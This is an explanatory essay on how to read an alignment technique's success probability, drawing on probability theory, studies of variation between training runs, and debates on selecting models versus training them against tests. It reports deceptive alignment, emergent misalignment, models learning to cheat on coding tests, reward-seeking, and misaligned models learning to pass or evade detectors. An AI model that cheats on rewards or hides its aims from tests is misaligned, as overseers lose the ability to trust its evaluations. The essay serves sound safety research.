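The National Academies panel gave an example. In one model, earthquakes strike at random across a region. A more detailed model contains many individual faults whose exact locations and stresses are unknown. Both give about the same average hazard, but in the detailed model much more of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. This doesn't matter to someone who decides by the average hazard, but someone who decides by percentiles, for instance by a level that experts are 90% sure the true hazard doesn't exceed, will get different answers from the two models.

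Machine-learning researchers disagree on the definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 ICLR blog post, considers a system that has narrowed the probability of an event to two candidates, 0 and 1. This is the purely epistemic reading of an alignment technique's success probability. The post cites support in the literature both for the view that the system's epistemic uncertainty is as large as possible and for the view that it is as small as possible.

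If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining candidates, it is at its maximum in this example, because 0 and 1 are as far apart as possible. If it means the number of candidates remaining, it is close to zero, because all but two have been ruled out. Other researchers define it by how far a case lies from the data the system has already seen, and the example doesn't contain enough information to work that out.

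The first of these definitions comes with a formula. It measures total uncertainty by entropy, in units called bits, with a fair coin flip having one bit. The aleatoric part (another spelling of aleatory) is the average entropy that would remain if we knew the true rate. The epistemic part is the rest. Any technique with a 90% chance of success in the next trial has a total of 0.469 bits, which the formula divides as follows:

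| Belief about the success rate q | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|
| certainly 0.9 | 0.469 | 0 |
| equally likely to be 1 or 0.8 | 0.361 | 0.108 |
| 90% on 1, 10% on 0 | 0 | 0.469 |

This division matches the two readings well, but its two parts are hard to estimate separately for real systems. The ICLR post describes a comparison of twelve methods by Mucsányi and colleagues. In every method, the estimates of the two parts ranked cases in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The post also points out that a chatbot's uncertainty about the right answer is irreducible if the conversation stops now, but reducible if the chatbot can ask the user a follow-up question. The post urges researchers to specify what they mean each time they use the two words, though it doesn't propose giving them up.

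According to the post, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen conclude that the label is the modeller's choice and communicates which uncertainties the modeller is trying to reduce. They still keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart because shared doubt creates dependence. This suggests answering the objection by dropping the labels and asking about the dependence directly.

A participant in the SketchyBot debate similarly argued that a risk can compound without any real randomness, as long as the trials are independent. The example was a system with perfectly good aims that still gives bad answers to certain trick questions, which make up 1% of everything a user could ask. The system can be deterministic, always giving the same answer to the same question. But the user doesn't know which ones are trick questions, so failures on two different questions are roughly independent from the user's point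 of view.

After 100 different questions, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 63%. The risk compounds even though it comes entirely from ignorance. If the user asks one question 100 times, the risk stays at 1%. When a single random event settles SketchyBot's values, the risk comes from chance but doesn't compound.

The critic may reply that dependence also varies with the model. It does vary with what a person knows, since a user with a map of the trick questions would no longer treat them as independent, but it doesn't vary with the labels. By de Finetti's theorem, a person's predictions about an exchangeable series of trials fix their belief distribution over the success rate. Two analysts who agree on all those predictions therefore have the same distribution, whatever they call its parts. If they disagree, further trials could test the point of disagreement. For example, the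 two earthquake models might give the same hazard for the next 50 years but lower their later estimates by different amounts after a quiet period.

The part of the distinction that survives therefore concerns how much we would learn from one trial about the outcome of the next, given what we know now. On the frequency reading we would learn nothing, and on the epistemic reading we would learn everything. The question of how much we would learn makes sense whether or not the world is deterministic, and its answer doesn't depend on which uncertainties we call aleatory.

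### Why equal credences can respond differently

Two people can both be 90% confident that the next training run will succeed and react quite differently when it fails. The philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, from *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), helps explain this by connecting credence with objective chance. If you are certain that an event has a chance x of happening, and the rest of your evidence bears on the outcome only through that chance, your credence in the event should also be x. In symbols, C(A | XE) = x, where C is a reasonable starting credence, A is the event, X is the proposition that its chance is x, and E is the rest of your evidence.

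Lewis asks the reader to imagine being sure that a coin is fair, and then learning that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. If you remain sure that the chance of heads is 50%, your credence in heads on the next toss should remain 50%. The past tosses matter only as evidence about whether the coin is fair, and you are already sure that it is. Lewis calls this kind of uncertainty resilient, a term he takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms.

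Someone who is unsure of the chance has a less resilient credence. In another of Lewis's examples, you give 27% credence to a 50% chance of heads, 22% to a 35% chance and 51% to an 80% chance. Your credence in heads should be the weighted average, 62%. If the coin then lands heads, and the chance is the same on every toss, your credence in another head should rise to about 68%, because the result favours the higher chances. Someone who was already certain of a 62% chance would stay at 62%.

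The same calculation separates three developers who all begin with 90% confidence in the next run:

| Belief about the success rate | Confidence after one failure | Confidence after one success |
|---|---|---|
| known to be 0.9 | 90% | 90% |
| Beta with a = 2.7, b = 0.3 | 67.5% | 92.5% |
| 90% on 1, 10% on 0 | 0% | 100% |

According to the wiki entry *credal resilience*, information is usually worth more to people whose credences have low resilience, because it is more likely to change their minds.

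Resilience has limits. If a reliable witness tells you how the coin landed, you shouldn't stay at 50%, because this evidence bears directly on the outcome. Lewis calls such evidence inadmissible. Likewise, a developer who knows that 90% of runs succeed should abandon that figure for a particular model once tests reveal a serious flaw in it.

Chances also change with time. Lewis imagines someone walking through a labyrinth who, at 11:00, has a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. A few wrong turns reduce the chance to 26% by 11:30, and better luck raises it to 78% by 11:45. If training is path-dependent, the chance that a run ends well could rise and fall in the same way, so anyone quoting a chance should specify the stage of training it refers to.

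Lewis's principle is about the chance in a single case, which he distinguishes from a frequency. A coin with a 50% chance of heads could land heads any number of times. *From Chance to Credence* warns that knowing only a frequency makes a credence less resilient than knowing a chance does. For instance, if a developer knows that exactly 90 of 100 models are aligned, then after finding ten misaligned ones, the developer should be certain that the rest are aligned. The principle applies better to new runs with arbitrary seeds, where each run has the same chance of success and a failure in one doesn't change the chances of the others.

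A resilient credence can also be a bad one. Lewis grants that someone who still believes a coin is fair after 86 heads in 100 tosses may be unreasonably stubborn. A developer who treats "90%" as a known success rate without the data to support it makes a similar mistake, and will see the next failure as ordinary bad luck when it should raise doubts about the technique.

### How to state the number

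Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, attribute much of the confusion to using one word for two ideas. They reserve "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, including trials that nobody has carried out, and "probability" for a degree of confidence. Someone asked what fraction of 10,000 coin tosses will be heads should answer with a curve that shows how probable each fraction is. Kaplan and Garrick call this format "probability of frequency".

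Nobody can recover the curve from its average, and Kaplan and Garrick think a single number contains too little information to communicate a risk. They also recommend a separate category for accidents nobody has thought of yet. Analysts can estimate the frequency of these accidents as they would for any other, using the evidence that none has happened so far.

They were more optimistic about agreement, holding that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same curve. Forecasts about AI differ widely. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.25 and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. Lohn suspects that some of this 250-fold gap comes from people using the same word to mean different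 things.

His example is a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. But only one of the six sides is certain to have a star, which gives a "Belief" of 1/6, and up to four could have one, which gives a "Plausibility" of 4/6. These terms come from a mathematical theory of evidence, in which the gap between the two values measures ignorance.

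Lohn proposes that experts report three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. A probability of 0.25 could come from an expert whose numbers are 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or from one who has almost no evidence either way and whose numbers are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. Policymakers who hear only "25%" can't tell these experts apart. Lohn therefore advises them to also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

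A belief distribution can also describe the die. The true rate of stars must be 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, so here Belief and Plausibility are the two ends of the range. Lohn's method lets analysts report those ends without inventing weights for the values between them. But his three numbers don't show what the trials share. The numbers for any single roll are the same whether ten rolls use one die, with the same hidden sides each time, or ten dice whose hidden sides were chosen separately and may differ.

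A clear statement about an alignment technique therefore has to define the trial, give a distribution over the success rate and explain what the trials have in common. A developer might write, "One trial is a training run of this recipe, and it succeeds if the model never sabotages its users' work during its first year in use. We have 72% credence that practically every run succeeds, 20% that nine in ten do, and 8% that none does. All the runs use the same data and the same human raters, so a flaw in either could affect every model. The 8% includes an allowance for shared flaws that we haven't thought of."

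One run still has a 90% chance of succeeding, but anyone can now also calculate that ten runs have about a 79% chance of all succeeding and an 8% chance of all failing. The statement also makes clear that these figures apply to separate training runs, not to ten copies of one model.

Many people will find it hard to give a full distribution, but they can at least say how confident they would be in the second run if the first failed. Their answer shows which reading they are closer to, though it isn't enough to predict a long series of runs. In the example, the developer's confidence would drop from 90% to 18%.

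## How much outcomes vary between training runs

The developer in that example thought that probably either practically every run of the recipe succeeds or nine in ten do. Which reading fits a recipe depends on how much chance differences between training runs change the outcome, so anyone with enough computing power could test this by repeating the training.

### Two pictures of training

Evan Hubinger described the two extremes in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He calls a model deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training only as a means to get through it and pursue a different goal later. A sincerely aligned model behaves the same way in training, so the training data can't determine which of the two a run produces. Hubinger argues that this depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally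 well.

One of his examples is a model that learns to tell one shape, always blue, from another, always red. It could do this by colour or by shape, but when researchers swap the colours, they find that it has always learned colour. A developer who wanted a shape detector would fail with every seed.

If path dependence is high, runs of the same training recipe can produce very different models, depending on what each run happens to learn along the way. If it is low, every run produces essentially the same model, the one that fits the data and is simplest by some measure built into the training method.

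If path dependence is high, an alignment technique could work in some training runs and fail in others, so its success probability is better read as a frequency. If path dependence is low, the technique would work in every run or in none, and the probability is better read as uncertainty about which. In the low case, Hubinger expects similar training processes to converge, not just runs that differ by random seed, so a flaw could recur in slightly different recipes, including those of other companies.

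Training runs can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with alignment. A hundred models might store their knowledge differently and write in different styles, yet all be aligned. Random differences between runs affect the success rate only if they change whether a run succeeds.

In answer to an audience question, Hubinger said there is "a whole continuum" of possibilities and that he was treating the two pictures as mutually exclusive for the purposes of the talk. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought either picture could be true. Someone who thinks the two equally likely, and gives a technique a 90% chance of working under either, should give the next run a 45% chance after one failure. The failure is equally likely under both pictures, so it doesn't favour either. The next run will also fail if path dependence is low, but still has a 90% chance of working if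 it is high.

The evidence that Hubinger cited is now mostly of historical interest. As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cited experiments in which researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, many times on the same data. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower task.) Some of the models behaved similarly on new kinds of test, and others behaved completely differently. Hubinger also pointed to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The same set-up sometimes produced a good model and sometimes one that had learned almost nothing.

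On the other side, he cited grokking, in which a small network trained on arithmetic seems to learn little of use for a long time and then settles on the exact algorithm, regardless of what it was doing before. He also cited work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared ordinary training with drawing weights at random until a network happens to fit the data. Each solution turned up about as often with either method, which suggests that the route training takes matters little. None of these experiments measured anything close to a language model's aims, or even its willingness to cause harm, though more recent ones have come closer.

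### What happens when researchers repeat the training

The 150 small models trained by Chang and colleagues show that one recipe can be path-dependent in one respect and much less so in another. Which test prompts get past a model's safeguards depends mostly on its pretraining run. The correlation between two models is 0.984 if they share a pretraining run and 0.811 if they share only a data recipe.

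Sampling noise can't explain the drop, because the researchers corrected for it. With only 20 responses per prompt, even two identical models' results would not correlate perfectly. The researchers estimated this noise by comparing each model's odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones.

They also looked for the source of the divergence. Reusing a seed made models only slightly more alike, with a correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds of the same recipe. Runs that shared only their starting weights or only their data order agreed no more closely (0.822 in both cases) than runs that shared neither (0.823). Neither the starting weights nor the data order seems to determine the outcome, and a developer can't remove this kind of variation by fixing the seed.

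The result held when the researchers varied the model size and the safety data. Sharing a pretraining run, and not just a recipe, raised the correlation by 0.171 in models with 1 billion parameters, and by slightly more in models with 150 million and 300 million. For the same base models, the increase was 0.178 with different safety data and 0.175 with the original data.

How *often* prompts get past the safeguards depends more on the recipe, which accounts for about half of the variation between models. The shares due to the pretraining run (interval 16% to 59%) and the post-training seed (11% to 37%) are as uncertain as the recipe's. A single model's rate typically lies about 3.4 percentage points from its recipe's average, and the averages of the 25 recipes differ from one another by about as much.

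Whether a spread of 3.4 points makes success a matter of chance depends on the developer's threshold for success. Suppose a recipe's models comply with 50% of the test prompts on average, and individual models follow a bell curve around that average. If success means complying with fewer than 57%, about 98% of runs succeed. If it means fewer than 50%, half of them do, and if it means fewer than 43%, only about 2% do. When a recipe's average is far from the threshold, nearly all runs succeed or nearly all fail, even though the models differ from one another. When the average is close to the threshold, even a small spread produces a mixture of successes and failures.

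Chang and colleagues varied all of pretraining, but many developers start from a finished model and can repeat only the fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the fine-tuning of 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. They were studying emergent misalignment, a side effect in which training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated matters.

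They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, power and violence, three times each, and another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 10. The measure of emergent misalignment was the gap between the two copies' average scores. They did this with two seeds and counted a run as affected if the gap was statistically significant. Five models showed the effect with at least one seed:

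| Model | Gap with seed 100 | Gap with seed 200 | Significant with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | seed 200 only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | seed 200 only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | seed 200 only |

Six other models showed no effect with either seed, and the twelfth has a result for only one seed. Among the 11 models with two results, 7 of the 22 runs were affected, or 32%. The same model's other run was affected for 4 of the 7 affected runs, but for only 3 of the 15 unaffected ones. For someone who knows only that their model is one of these 11, the result of one run therefore helps considerably in predicting the next but doesn't determine it. The correlation between trials thus falls between what a pure failure rate would imply and what pure uncertainty about whether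 the technique works would imply.

These counts are fragile. With seed 100, Llama-3.1-70B had a p-value of 0.051, just above the 0.05 cutoff for counting a model as affected. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) Including it would change the figures to 6 out of 8 and 2 out of 14. A significant result with one seed and a non-significant one with another also doesn't prove that the runs differed, since both could be noisy measurements of a similar effect. The gap was larger with seed 200 in all five models, which may be a coincidence or may come from something those runs shared, such as the order of the training examples.

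Whether two runs agree can also depend on when training stops. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during about 40 steps of fine-tuning and looked for the last copy without a significant effect. For Qwen3-235B, this was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Stopping at step 24 would have produced one affected model and one unaffected one, while training to the end would have produced two affected models.

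Outcomes also depend on the training data. When the researchers replaced the insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models scored worse on the same sentences. They explain that the medical advice overlaps directly with what the test measures, whereas insecure code is only indirectly connected to harm and deception. Data that push a model strongly enough toward failure can make it practically certain, and the choice of model and seed can matter more when the push is weaker.

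In an earlier experiment, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used five seeds for each combination of two small models and two harmless, general-purpose datasets (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*). They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. The largest gap they report between seeds was for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that gap probably comes from randomness in the model's answers.

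However, fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case. If success means that fine-tuning leaves a model as safe as before, every run failed, and the seed affected only how badly. Harmfulness was much lower when the researchers fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, so the shared cause seems to be mainly the new content, not the process of fine-tuning.

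### Ten thousand answers from one model

Researchers who want to know how well a recipe works often train one model and test it on thousands of prompts. This gives them a precise estimate for that model. But if a trial is a training run, they have observed only one trial, however many answers they collect. Treating the answers as separate trials of the recipe is a unit-of-analysis error.

A formula shows why more answers don't help. Say that the average scores of a recipe's models have variance V around the recipe's own average, and that a single model's answers have variance W around that model's average. If researchers train m models and collect k independent answers from each, their estimate for the recipe has variance

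V/m + W/(mk).

Collecting more answers per model increases k and shrinks W/(mk) towards zero, but only more training runs can reduce V/m. The figures from Chang and colleagues follow this pattern. A recipe estimate from one model has a typical error of 3.44 points, and one from three separately pretrained models has a typical error of 1.99 points, which is 3.44 divided by the square root of 3.

The error can make a chance difference between models look like an effect of the technique. Suppose a laboratory trains one model with technique A and one with technique B, collects 10,000 answers from each, and finds that 50% of A's answers and 45% of B's are bad. If the only uncertainty counted is the sampling error in the answers, the difference is about seven times its standard error and seems far too large to be chance. But if models from a single recipe typically lie 3.44 points from their average,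 two models trained with the same technique would differ by at least 5 points about 30% of the time. In the real data, comparisons that used one model per recipe ranked the two recipes wrongly 23.4% of the time, taking the average of all six models per recipe as the correct ranking.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) shows that a single training run can be very misleading. Mendi and Bent used reinforcement learning to train a model to decide when to speak in a group conversation and when to stay silent. One version of the reward depended only on whether the decision was correct. The other added a bonus if the decision depended on the reasoning the model had written beforehand, which would make that reasoning more useful to someone overseeing the model.

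To measure this dependence, they compared the model's decisions after half of its reasoning with its decisions after meaningless filler of the same length. A positive score means that the real reasoning kept decisions closer to those the model made with its full reasoning. They trained three models with each reward:

| Reward | Dependence on reasoning | p-value from individual test items |
|---|---|---|
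| correct decisions only | +0.046 | 0.02 |
| correct decisions only | −0.070 | 0.0015 |
| correct decisions only | +0.110 | 0.00000025 |
| with reasoning bonus | +0.080 | 0.00012 |
| with reasoning bonus | +0.110 | 0.0000087 |
| with reasoning bonus | +0.063 | 0.0013 |

All six results are statistically significant by the usual standard, yet two of the models trained with the same reward gave clearly opposite results. Each p-value is valid for the particular trained model it describes, but provides almost no evidence about what the reward does in general.

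The average score is about 0.03 without the bonus and 0.08 with it. This difference is small compared with the range of 0.18 among the three runs without the bonus, so Mendi and Bent conclude that the training run is the right unit for comparing rewards. Even a larger difference would have been weak evidence with only three runs per reward. In an exact permutation test, the p-value is the share of possible splits of the results into two groups that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Six results can be split into two labelled groups of three in 20 ways, and swapping the labels always gives a difference of the same size, so the p-value can't be below 2/20, or 0.1.

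Some findings hold even when the unit of analysis changes. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether developers can prepare a model so that learning to cheat doesn't make it misaligned more broadly. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to cheat on coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The documents changed what the model said about cheating, but it still became misaligned, and more so than models that had never seen them.

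The error bars in the paper's main chart come from evaluation samples pooled across runs. Pooling can underestimate the variation between runs, so an appendix repeats the analysis with one score per run. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and the actual division is the most extreme. This gives a p-value of 1/126, or about 0.008, the lowest possible with groups of this size. When one of the three evaluations is left out, the p-value rises to 2/126, or about 0.016.

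Copies saved at different stages of one run aren't separate trials either, because each is the previous copy with more training. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI used such copies in 2026 to study how reinforcement learning makes models reward-seeking, meaning that they pursue whatever produces the reward instead of the task itself. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported a failed attempt to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after this kind of training. The failure could come from Olmo 3's different training recipe, the details of the replication or chance in a single run. Separating these explanations would require more runs of each recipe.

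### What makes runs converge or diverge

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* uses two factors to predict which patterns of thought a trained model will have: how far a pattern leads to behaviour that training rewards, and how likely the pattern was to begin with. Runs that start from the same model and use the same recipe share both factors, which makes their outcomes more similar. Outcomes can still differ by chance because reinforcement learning scores only a sample of the possible responses and adjusts the model based on those scores, and different runs draw different samples.

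Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows how small differences can grow. The model in these simulations chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same high reward while the third earns less. The model keeps a score for each action, and a higher score makes the action more likely. If action i has probability πᵢ and reward rᵢ, and the average reward is r̄, the score changes at each step in proportion to

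πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

Training makes an action more likely if its reward is above average, and the effect is stronger if the model already chooses that action often. For instance, if the two good actions have probabilities of 20% and 10%, training pushes the first up twice as strongly, although its reward is no higher. This widens its lead, so the difference in the next push is larger. Geodesic calls this "rich-get-richer".

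Under the exact formula, two equally good actions that start out equally likely stay that way. But when each update uses only a limited number of sampled actions, one of them comes up more often in the first few steps by luck, and the feedback amplifies its lead. Simulated runs that start identically therefore end up with different actions. Outcomes vary less when each update uses more samples and makes a smaller change, because the luck averages out. They also vary less when one action starts with a large enough lead, because most runs then end up with that action.

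When behaviours earn unequal rewards, training runs eventually converge on the behaviour that earns more. In another simulation, the model can do a task honestly, which succeeds 80% of the time, or cheat, which always earns the reward. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the model learns the honest method first. Further training still moves it towards cheating, because cheating earns slightly more reward on average. After a limited number of steps, runs from the same starting point can differ widely, because some have found the cheat and others haven't. The same recipe could therefore have a moderate success rate after short training and fail every time after long training.

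Rewards can't have this effect on differences that don't affect them. Geodesic also simulates two motives that produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere, a simple version of Hubinger's problem of sincere and deceptive alignment. No reward favours either motive, so which one prevails depends on the initial mixture and on luck. Runs that began with different mixtures looked the same throughout training, but only the one that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well in new situations. Geodesic warns that these toy models don't prove that real language models behave this way.

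However, work on language models has derived similar equations. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives one in which the change in a response's probability is roughly its current probability multiplied by the pull of training, plus noise. The noise comes partly from which prompts appear and partly from which responses end up in each update's batch. Runs of one recipe begin with the same pull but receive different noise, so whether they reach the same outcome depends on whether the pull or the noise is larger in the early steps.

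A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait is associated with success. The paper simulated a small system, keeping the reward the same in every simulation and changing only how the trait was linked to the actions. Traits that tended to accompany well-rewarded actions became more common, but a trait could not spread if no action showed it at the start.

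Real language models give almost every response some tiny probability, so for them the question is whether a run ever samples the trait. Consider a run that samples 100,000 responses. If one response in a thousand shows the trait, every run will practically certainly come across it. If one in ten million does, only about 1% of runs will. If one in 100,000 does, about 63% of runs will meet it at least once and 37% never will. Runs are therefore most likely to disagree about traits that are rare but not too rare. (Meeting a trait once doesn't guarantee that it spreads, so the actual differences could be larger or smaller.)

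Jose and Stastny found that raising the starting probability of a behaviour in a full-sized model made an outcome that had been a matter of chance nearly certain. Their documents described ways of cheating favourably, and the model then learned to cheat faster and more reliably. After 10 to 15 steps of reinforcement learning, nearly every run was cheating.

Varied training may do the same for traits that help with many tasks. A trick that works on one kind of problem is rewarded only there, while a general habit, such as working out what the grader will reward, can be rewarded on every task. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough. The diversity needed roughly follows a power law in the trait's initial rarity. On this account, training on more varied tasks should make runs more consistent in whether they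 produce reward-seeking, with all of them producing it.

Trait Selection Decomposition is an attempt to measure which pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced the framework in December and tested it on several models and training set-ups. If developers could compare the pressure on a trait with the noise in their training updates, they could estimate whether runs will produce similar results without repeating all of them, though they would still need to know which traits to measure.

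### What nobody has repeated

Most of the gaps in this evidence exist because training models is expensive. Chang and colleagues trained models no larger than 1 billion parameters because their design needs several complete pretraining runs of each recipe. They mention an earlier project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, each taking about 15,000 GPU hours. Frontier models are far more expensive to train, and no developer appears to have published repeated full-scale training runs of one.

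Schreiber and Goldstein included a model with 671 billion parameters, but they repeated only a short fine-tuning that adjusted small matrices added to the model, so all the copies came from one pretraining run. If a flaw in that run made every copy susceptible, the experiment would show a systematic weakness, but it would not show whether another pretraining run would have had the same flaw.

Results from two or even five seeds are also consistent with a wide range of success rates. If a recipe works half the time, two runs will still agree half the time. If it fails in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that five runs will all succeed. One clear difference is enough to show that runs vary, but a few matching runs are much weaker evidence that they don't.

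The experiments also measure things that tests can detect, such as harmful answers, and a model that hides its aims would pass such tests. Larger updates and longer, more varied training could make behaviour that affects reward vary less between runs in frontier models than in small ones. There is less reason to expect this of motives that don't affect reward, which would still depend on the starting model and chance. Two frontier models trained with the same recipe could then get nearly identical scores while having different motives.

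## What retraining and resampling can change

Suppose a test shows that a newly trained model is misaligned. Its developers could rerun the same recipe with a new seed, change the recipe, switch to another alignment technique, or keep training the model until it passes the test. An option will not help if it leaves the cause of the misalignment in place.

### What each response leaves in place

Retraining with a new seed changes only the chance events in the stages of training that the developers repeat. The recipe and everything the model learned in earlier stages stay the same. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding pretraining documents about well-behaved AI systems cut a model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and some of the effect remained after post-training. If bad pretraining data caused the misalignment, every model produced by repeating only the safety training starts with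 the same problem.

Changing the training recipe fixes a failure only if the change affects its cause. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, when Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning. The model had begun to address comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none. It had also learned to add too many caveats, because a reward meant to encourage honesty gave higher scores for them. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved three days earlier and changed the training environment (the simulated tasks the model practises on) before continuing.

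Retraining with a new seed would probably not have removed the caveats, because the model would still have been rewarded for them. But returning to the model from three days earlier kept everything it had learned before then, and the change could fix only faults that Anthropic had noticed. In April the company froze changes to its environments for about a month to review them, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

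Developers can sometimes check a new recipe before running it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts from the training data whether fine-tuning will make a model misaligned. In tests on models stronger than any used to build the forecaster, it was given pairs of cases, one that turned out misaligned and one that didn't. It rated the misaligned case as riskier 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is too inaccurate to replace a training run, but it could weed out some poor recipes.

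Switching to a different technique changes more than retraining or resampling does, but it usually keeps the same pretrained model, test and developers' idea of good behaviour. The online essay *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that alignment ideas come from one community, sometimes even from one person, and that people in this community constantly discuss ideas with each other. It adds that these ideas all depend on the same internet data and the same limited understanding of AI.

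Further training against the test changes the least, because it continues from the same model. Even training on good examples can improve a test score faster than it repairs the rest of the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) took a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. The main misalignment score, based on 44 prompts, recovered within 35 steps. Other measures took longer, and a pattern of internal activity that the researchers link to a "toxic persona" may not have returned to its original level. If developers train on the test itself, the score could become even less representative of the model as a whole.

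### Selecting models and training them to pass

In March 2025 an AI safety researcher posted a thought experiment that compares two uses of a test. In it, developers have a long list of ideas for training an aligned AI, but only 10% of them work. Their test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. One strategy is to pick an idea at random, train a model with it and test the model after training. If the model fails, the developers discard it and try another idea, until a model passes.

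Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 would produce aligned models, and 90 of those would pass. The other 900 would produce misaligned models, and 90 of those would pass. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned, so this strategy raises the chance of alignment from 10% to 50%. Because 18% of all models pass, getting one that passes takes between five and six attempts on average.

The alternative is to penalise the model during training for failing the test. The thought experiment assumes that for any misaligned model that fails, a small change to the weights would give a misaligned model that passes. Training makes many small changes that reduce the penalty, so it will probably make this one before it makes the model aligned. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance of alignment stays at about 10%. The researcher admitted that this isn't a mathematical result, because nobody can be sure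 which path training would take.

Selection discards models that would fail and doesn't affect how the others came about, so a pass is as good a sign as before. Training instead turns models that would fail into models that pass. The post compares the two strategies to ways of finding a French speaker to receive a million pounds. If you stop strangers in the street and ask them to translate a sentence, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If you advertise the sentence and the prize on a poster, anyone can look up the answer.

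In practice the line is less sharp. Developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, rather than picking ideas at random, so they can drift towards ideas that happen to suit the test. The researcher thinks this does far less damage than training does. Another participant in these debates described a spectrum of uses for a detector of bad intentions. At one end, developers use it as a penalty in training. Next, they use it to choose between recipes, then to find out what went wrong and correct that. At the far end, they stop AI development until someone finds a different approach. Each step puts less pressure on models to hide their thinking. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) took a middle course, using a lie detector to label training data but not as a direct penalty, to avoid teaching models to evade it.

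One objection to the thought experiment is that its numbers are too favorable. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, selection raises the chance of alignment to 2%. The researcher accepted this and said things would then look bleak.

*when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, written in reply to the thought experiment, objects that training against a test is sometimes the better choice. It starts from Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence. The rule is simplest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

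odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models).

With selection, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and aligned models pass 9 times as often as misaligned ones, so a model that passes has even odds of being aligned. Training against the test lowers this ratio of pass rates, but it may also raise the share of models that are aligned. If the ratio falls to 3, training must raise that share from 10% to 25% to match selection. If every model now passes, the ratio is 1 and the share must reach 50%.

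The essay suggests that such gains are most likely early in training, when a model is too weak to fool the test and its values are still forming. They matter most to a developer with a small budget. An organisation might accept discarding several $10 billion runs, but one that can afford only a single run may have to use the model even if it fails, in which case selection achieves nothing. The essay also warns that a badly chosen test can do harm. For example, rewarding a model for confessing few mistakes could favour a misaligned model that never confesses over an honest one with small flaws.

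There is some evidence that training against a test can help, and the thought experiment doesn't rule this out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company built new evaluations from failures it had seen in a model designed for long tasks. Improving on these evaluations also led to safer behaviour in use. One change trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, which addressed a cause of the failures as well as the score. OpenAI could also watch what the model did afterwards. A developer worried about hidden aims has no such check, and so has a much stronger reason to keep the test out of training.

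### When the ideas fail together

The 50% also depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently. One commenter expected a lot of correlation, with a decent chance that alignment is easy and many ideas work, and a decent chance that it is hard and basically none do. The researcher agreed, but doubted that every idea would work even if alignment is easy, and so thought testing would still be useful.

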